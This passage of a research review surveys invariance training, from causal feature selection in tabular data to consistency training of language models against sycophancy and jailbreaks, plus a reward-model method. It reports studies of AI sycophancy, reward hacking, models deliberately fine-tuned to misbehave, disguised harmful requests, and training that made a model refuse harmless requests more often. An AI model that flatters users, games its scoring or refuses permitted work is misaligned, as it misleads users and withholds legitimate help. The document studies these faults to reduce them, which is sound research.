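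The last assumption can fail even if every label is correct. If the only traffic lights in the training data are red and labelled "stop", then turning them green contradicts nothing in the data, and a flexible network can fit the green copies with the label "stop". A low loss on transformed copies means that the training data contain no strong evidence against the transformation, but that evidence may be missing only because the data include no photographs of green lights.

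Even a transformation known to be valid is useful only if the network learns to ignore it. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies this with small transformers that classify sets of points in space. On a synthetic dataset, the networks learned to ignore rotation, translation and changes of scale from only a few transformed copies per example. They needed many more for transformations that change angles, such as shearing, and did worse even then. On real shapes, combinations of rotation and translation were harder to learn than either alone. For each simple transformation, the networks were also at least partly invariant to larger changes than any in training. The labels were invariant by design, so the results show how easily a network learns an invariance, not whether real data have it.

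### Causal features against all features

All these methods are based on the idea that a model should predict from causes. Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), tested this idea on 16 tasks with tabular data, where each column is a named feature such as age or education. The tasks covered health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, and each had separate training and test domains.

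For every task, Nastl and Hardt used existing research to select the features that almost certainly influence the label. They also defined a wider set of "arguably causal" features, which adds those that plausibly influence the label or where causation may run both ways. In the diabetes task, for example, education and former smoking are causal and obesity is arguably causal. High blood pressure is anti-causal, meaning diabetes causes it. They then tuned many kinds of model on each set, training about 42,000 models in the main experiments.

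Models trained on all the features had the highest accuracy, within the margin of error, in all 16 tasks, both in the training domain and in the new one. In 7 of the tasks, accuracy also dropped significantly less between domains with all the features than with only the causal ones. It dropped less with the causal features in only one task, predicting deaths in hospital, where the model just gave the most common answer. Adding anti-causal features to the causal ones improved accuracy in new domains in all five tasks that had any. Invariant risk minimisation and four other causal methods never beat standard models trained on the arguably causal features.

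Nastl and Hardt stress that this doesn't contradict the theory. Causal predictors have the best worst-case performance when the other features can change by any amount, and their simulations suggest that causal features win only when the change is strong. In the horses and camels example, the background rule beats the shape rule in any domain where the background agrees with the label more than 80% of the time, so it would still win if agreement fell from 95% to 85%. If domains differ only in how common each input is, the most accurate predictor is the same in all of them, so there is no reason to discard any features.

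*Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) includes a theorem that a model using only causal variables has the best worst-case performance. However, in the paper's tests of generalisation on intensive care data, the version of its model that used all variables did better.

*When Shift Happens* (2025), by Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, offers another explanation, that hidden causes of both the features and the label become more or less common between domains. Suppose that, among people with identical recorded causes, 10% in one domain and 50% in another have an unrecorded illness. If the illness raises the risk of an outcome from 10% to 60%, the average risk is 15% in the first domain and 35% in the second. A predictor trained in the first domain on only the recorded causes will therefore be wrong in the second.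 Adding a column that reveals the illness, such as a prescription, would correct it, even though the prescription doesn't cause the outcome. In the structural model of Wang and colleagues, this shift changes the distribution of the noise η, which their theorems assume stays the same. *When Shift Happens* proves that under such shifts a model has to learn relations specific to each domain as well as invariant ones.

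Their comparison uses the same three groups of features. The table gives accuracy in new domains, in per cent.

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees (XGBoost) | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Standard neural network | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| GroupDRO | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
| Risk extrapolation (VREx) | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

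Most of the improvement comes from moving from the causal to the arguably causal features. Adding the remaining features changes accuracy by less than 2 points, and lowers it for three of the five methods. So the causal sets probably did badly largely because they left out real causes. For hospital deaths, the causal set had 5 of the 7,491 features. Nastl and Hardt likewise found that in 15 of the 16 tasks, accuracy dropped about as much between domains with the arguably causal features as with all features.

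Dropping a column is equivalent to making a model invariant to every possible change in that column, so these experiments are relevant to known transformations. But changing the background of an animal photo leaves the whole animal visible, whereas a table of personal data rarely records every cause of an illness or a lost job. Randomising a non-causal column in such a table can therefore remove the only information about an unmeasured cause.

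## Experiments on language models

A language model can rely on a cue in its prompt much as an image classifier can rely on the background. A cue is text that points to an answer without giving valid evidence for it. For example, if a user asks a multiple-choice question and adds "I believe the answer is B", many models become more likely to answer B, even on questions they get right without the cue. This is a form of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's stated view. The transformation T adds a cue to a clean prompt x, and the aim is a model that answers T(x) the same way it answers x.

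### Matching outputs or activations

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of training for this. An existing method, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), matches the model's outputs. The model first answers the clean prompt, and ordinary fine-tuning then trains it to give the same answer, word for word, to the prompt with the cue.

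Their own method, activation consistency training (ACT), matches the model's internal state. At each layer l, the network computes a vector of numbers, called activations, for each position t in the prompt. ACT minimises

average over l and t of ‖ h(T(x))ₗₜ − h₀(x)ₗₜ ‖²,

where h gives the activations of the model in training and h₀ those of the original model, which stay fixed. The average covers only the stretch of text at the end that both prompts share, because training at every position was unstable. This is a consistency penalty on activations, without the usual loss on true labels.

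To check that matching activations could work, they copied the clean activations into Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, while it processed prompts with cues. The model then avoided the user's wrong answer on 86% of questions, up from 49%. Copying the activations of a single layer raised the figure only to 65%.

They then trained four Gemma models and the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash on questions where the user preferred a wrong answer. The test questions came from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The table shows the percentage of the time each model avoided the user's wrong answer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to prefer its clean answer to the one it gave with the cue. The last column shows the results of fine-tuning on answers from an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo.

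| Model | No training | BCT | ACT | DPO | Older model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 64.0 | 72.0 | 61.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 82.4 | 71.9 | 70.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 | 66.1 | 64.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 | 72.5 | 73.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 | 73.0 | 81.4 |

Both consistency methods added about 10 to 15 points on the Gemma models. On Gemini, which had less room to improve, BCT added 3.2 points. ACT's gain of 0.7 points was within the margin of error and came with a 2.5-point fall in accuracy on unmodified questions. BCT changed that accuracy by less than 2 points on every model.

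Irpan and colleagues also trained models to resist harmful requests that users had disguised. BCT helped much more than ACT, but it made Gemini refuse harmless requests more often.

### The model's own answers as targets

BCT and ACT use the original model's behaviour on clean prompts in place of the true labels that the consistency penalty uses in the image experiments.

Using the model's own answers to questions without a cue as training targets saves the work of collecting labels and keeps the targets up to date. Training Gemini on GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers instead cut its accuracy on unmodified questions from 90.3% to 66.4%. But the model's own mistakes also become targets. If it answers half the questions correctly without a cue, a perfectly consistent model will also answer half correctly with any cue. Training on true labels could have corrected some of the wrong answers.

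Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their methods could make a model consistently unsafe, so for harmful requests they kept only the training examples where the model had refused the undisguised version.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, fine-tuned open models to have one of four faults and then applied seven consistency methods, including BCT and ACT. To produce sycophancy, they trained models on arithmetic problems in which the user's answer was always correct and the model confirmed it. These models also confirmed wrong answers. The table gives the average change in the rate of each fault, in percentage points, over 20 runs per method.

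| Fault | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting flaws in how a task is scored | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Broad misbehaviour after training on narrow bad advice | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Using misleading words to rate restaurant reviews | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 | +10.0 |

ACT reduced sycophancy in only 2 of the 20 runs. BCT reduced it in 7, which is not significantly different from chance. Neither method gave significant results for restaurant reviews, the fault closest to the spurious features in the photo studio.

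Africa and Mani attribute the difference from the earlier results to the models each study started with. Irpan and colleagues used ordinary models, whose answers to clean prompts are usually not sycophantic, whereas the deliberately sycophantic models often gave sycophantic answers even to clean prompts. A clean prompt states no view to agree with, so the sycophancy in those answers may have been a general habit of praise and confirmation, which Africa and Mani observed in the sycophantic outputs.

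The risk also seems to depend on earlier training. With the five other methods, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points on average in the base versions of Llama, an open model family, but hardly changed (−0.2 points) in the versions already trained to follow instructions.

### When a cue contains information

A user's opinion doesn't change the correct answer to a factual question, so adding it to the prompt is a causal invariant transformation, even if the user is an expert. The opinion can still be evidence about which answer is correct. Suppose that without a cue, a model gives option A a probability of 50%, B 30%, and C and D 10% each. The user then suggests B. Suppose also that users who are wrong choose a wrong option at random. If users are right 25% of the time, the suggestion contains no information and the probabilities should stay the same, but if they are right 70% of the time, the probability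 of B should rise to 75%.

Ignoring the cue does not reduce accuracy if the cue contains no information about the answer, or if the model already answers correctly without it. Otherwise, invariance keeps unreliable users from misleading the model but lowers its accuracy with reliable ones. Irpan and colleagues could not have observed this loss, because their test cues always named a wrong answer.

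In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) also tested cues that named the correct answer. They trained two small models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on the same 1,213 questions with each of four methods: BCT, ACT, AttCT and RMCT. AttCT matches attention patterns, which determine how much the model draws on each part of the prompt. RMCT uses reinforcement learning to make the model give the suggested letter about as often with the cue as without it.

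All four training methods reduced the effect of wrong cues of the trained type. On questions it could answer correctly without a cue, Gemma followed the wrong cue 49% of the time before training and between 9% and 26% afterwards, depending on the method. Llama's rate fell from 56% to between 4% and 35%. Training had a weaker effect on how often the models followed five other types of cue, and BCT had no effect on these on average for Llama.

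Correct cues lost about as much influence as wrong ones. The clearest test took questions that the model answered wrongly without a cue and added a cue suggesting either the correct option or another wrong one. With ACT, for example, Llama's rate of following correct cues fell from 66% to 18%, and its rate for wrong cues from 57% to 15%. Across the four methods and two models, the fall for correct cues was between 2 percentage points smaller and 7 points larger than the fall for wrong cues.

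A second comparison used different questions for the two kinds of cue. It measured how much less often the model followed wrong cues on questions it could already answer (the "harmful drop") and correct cues on questions it couldn't (the "helpful drop"). Gupta and colleagues would count a method as selective if the helpful drop were at most half the harmful drop. The helpful drop was 1.10 to 1.32 times the harmful drop for Gemma and 1.24 to 1.36 times for Llama, except for BCT on Llama, where the ratio was 3.55, mainly because the harmful drop was only 4 points.

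The first test is harder than the second because the model doesn't know the answer and a bare suggestion doesn't indicate whether it is right. The model can be selective only if it has partial knowledge, such as having the correct option as a close second choice. In the second test, it could rely on its own answer when confident and on the user when unsure.

### Why the objectives reward ignoring the cue

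A model that ignored the cue would minimise all four training objectives. Its output would match the BCT target, which the original model produced without seeing the cue. Its activations and attention patterns would match those for the clean prompt, and it would give the suggested letter equally often with and without the cue. None of the objectives rewards a model for using a correct cue.

The training data gave little reason to trust the cues either. Only 239 of the 1,213 cues gave the correct answer, about the same rate as guessing among five options. On 144 of those 239 questions for Gemma and 114 for Llama, the BCT target disagreed with the cue, so BCT trained the model to reject a correct suggestion in favour of its own wrong answer.

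Gupta and colleagues tried two changes to the BCT targets. The first adjusted the model's clean answer with the same kind of probability calculation as above, treating cues as 80% reliable. The second used true labels to correct wrong targets when the cue was right, and dropped the remaining wrong targets. Neither change made the model selective. On Gemma, the ratio of helpful to harmful drop was 1.45 for the first and 1.06 for the second, compared with 1.26 for ordinary BCT, and both were less effective than ordinary BCT against wrong cues.

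A model can become consistent without becoming better, since a model that always answers D is perfectly invariant. After RMCT training, Gemma answered D on 54% of questions without cues, and at higher learning rates it gave the same letter almost every time.

### Cues in other places

In training, every cue came before the question. The table shows what percentage of the original tendency to follow wrong cues each method removed when the same cues appeared elsewhere. Negative numbers mean the model followed wrong cues more often than before.

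| Model and method | Before the question | Just before the options | Just after the options | End of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BCT | 95.1 | 88.5 | 40.3 | 18.0 |
| Gemma, ACT | 92.0 | 79.1 | 12.7 | 9.3 |
| Gemma, AttCT | 91.2 | 78.4 | 6.4 | 2.5 |
| Gemma, RMCT | 92.4 | 91.8 | 54.2 | 38.2 |
| Llama, BCT | 72.0 | 45.5 | −15.2 | −20.7 |
| Llama, ACT | 92.5 | 69.8 | 9.5 | 7.1 |
| Llama, AttCT | 92.0 | 66.5 | 7.4 | 5.4 |
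| Llama, RMCT | 97.3 | 92.3 | 74.7 | 61.5 |

The effect faded when the cue came after the answer options, except with RMCT on Llama, where it mostly persisted. RMCT on Gemma seemed fairly robust mostly because the model preferred D. A stricter count that corrects for this preference gives 18% with the cue just after the options and 10% with the cue at the end.

In the terms used for images, the set of transformations was too small. When Gupta and colleagues placed the BCT training cues at all four positions, the effect extended to the end of the prompt on both models. But on Llama, this halved the effect for cues before the question, and correct cues still lost influence.

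They also studied how the remaining errors arise inside the network. Earlier work had found that a few attention heads, which move information between parts of the prompt, carry a cue's influence to the answer. Resetting these heads to their values without the cue corrected between 60% and 91% of the errors that cues still caused after training. Resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. The original models gave similar results, so the training seems to weaken the cue's influence but leave it passing through the same heads. For ACT and AttCT, the changes that weakened it were mainly in layers before these heads.

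Gupta and colleagues wrote down their predictions before running each experiment, and 14 of the 27 outcomes matched. They correctly predicted that every method would weaken correct cues and that the same heads would carry the remaining errors in Llama. The comparisons of correct and wrong cues were exploratory. The models had to answer with a single letter, but BCT and RMCT were designed for models that write out their reasoning first, so the results may differ for such models.

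### Resisting pressure and accepting evidence

Other kinds of training can cause a similar problem. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) had a model answer a question and then sent it a second message. The message disputed the answer without evidence if it was correct, or gave a reference note supporting the correct answer if it was wrong.

One study used DPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to keep correct answers under pressure. On a fact-checking dataset, the trained model gave up correct answers 32.9 points less often, but it corrected wrong answers 48.9 to 53.7 points less often when it received real evidence. But on questions about obscure facts, the same training improved both behaviours.

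On the fact-checking dataset, training on both kinds of example made the model give up correct answers 26.4 points less often and use evidence slightly more often. But across the four models that Ma and colleagues tested, this training still left a trade-off on one to three of the four datasets.

### Edits that should change a score and edits that should not

Crome, a method for reward models, also combines examples of what to ignore with examples of what to notice. A reward model scores a language model's answers during training, so the language model can learn to exploit any shortcut in the scores. For instance, if the better answers in its training comparisons tended to be longer, the reward model may come to favour length itself.

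In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) add two kinds of comparison to the reward model's training data. For the first, a language model lists the qualities that should matter, such as accuracy and relevance. It then rewrites an answer to make one of these qualities better or worse, changing as little else as possible. The reward model learns to score the better version higher.

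For the second, they take two answers, attach both to an unrelated question and label the pair a tie. Neither answer is relevant to the new question, so differences in length or style should not affect the scores.

Let Δ be the score of the first answer minus that of the second, and let σ be the logistic function, which converts Δ into the probability that the first is better. The losses are

−log σ(Δ) when the first answer is better, and

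−½ [ log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ) ] for a tie.

The first loss falls as the better answer's lead grows, and the second, the tie loss, is lowest when the scores are equal. The tie loss therefore acts as a consistency penalty. The first loss, which also applies to the original comparisons, prevents the model from ignoring everything.

Crome partly reverses the approach used for images, because it starts from a language model's list of what matters and needs no list of what doesn't. Srivastava and colleagues also tried paraphrasing an answer and labelling the two versions a tie, but they warn that a paraphrase can accidentally change the content, which would make the transformation invalid. Unrelated questions avoid this risk because they leave the answers unchanged. They also help with side effects of the quality edits. If a clearer version of an answer is also longer, attaching both versions to an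 unrelated question teaches the model not to reward the extra length.

RewardBench measures how often a reward model prefers the better of two answers. The table gives the percentage accuracy of reward models that are built from Gemma-2-9B and compare two answers directly. RRM is an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons.

| Training method | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
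|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original comparisons only | 97.9 | 63.6 | 77.5 | 85.9 | 81.2 |
| RRM | 97.1 | 71.1 | 74.7 | 87.3 | 82.5 |
| Crome | 97.5 | 72.3 | 87.1 | 94.4 | 87.8 |

Across three base models and two types of reward model, Crome's average was 1.1 to 5.5 points above RRM's. The gains were largest in safety and reasoning, while Crome did worse than RRM on hard chat in three of the six comparisons. Some of the benefit comes from the language model that makes the edits. When Srivastava and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.0 Flash with the open model Gemma-3-27B, Crome's lead over RRM in the table's setting halved to 2.6 points.

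Another benchmark, reWordBench, alters the inputs in 23 ways that preserve their meaning. Crome did better than the other methods on 21 of them. But its accuracy fell by 19.8% from RewardBench to reWordBench, while RRM's fell by 21.5%, so most of Crome's lead reflects higher accuracy in general rather than greater robustness. The tie comparisons did contribute, since every version of Crome that included some did better than one with only the quality edits.

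### The case for training on consistency in general

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should train language models for consistency much more widely. Standard training judges each answer separately, but sycophancy may be visible only by comparing a model's answers to the same question when users state different opinions. They propose scoring related answers together and adding this score to the ordinary training objective. This approach has the same form as the consistency penalty for images. Their framework also covers cases where the answer should change. For example, a model that learns a new fact should reject statements that contradict it.

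They don't want models to be perfectly consistent, and they describe several risks. A model could avoid contradicting itself by giving vague or overcautious answers, which is one reason to keep the ordinary training objective. Too much consistency could make a model rigid where context should matter. A model could also consistently follow an unsafe policy. They also note that building invariances into networks has often helped less than using larger models and more data.

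Another objection is that the approach only moves the difficulty to deciding which answers should agree. Pres and colleagues reply that it's easier to judge whether two answers are consistent than to write a good answer. That is true when a user suggests an answer, since anyone can check whether the model answered the same way with and without the suggestion. But deciding whether the answer should have stayed the same requires knowing how reliable the user is.
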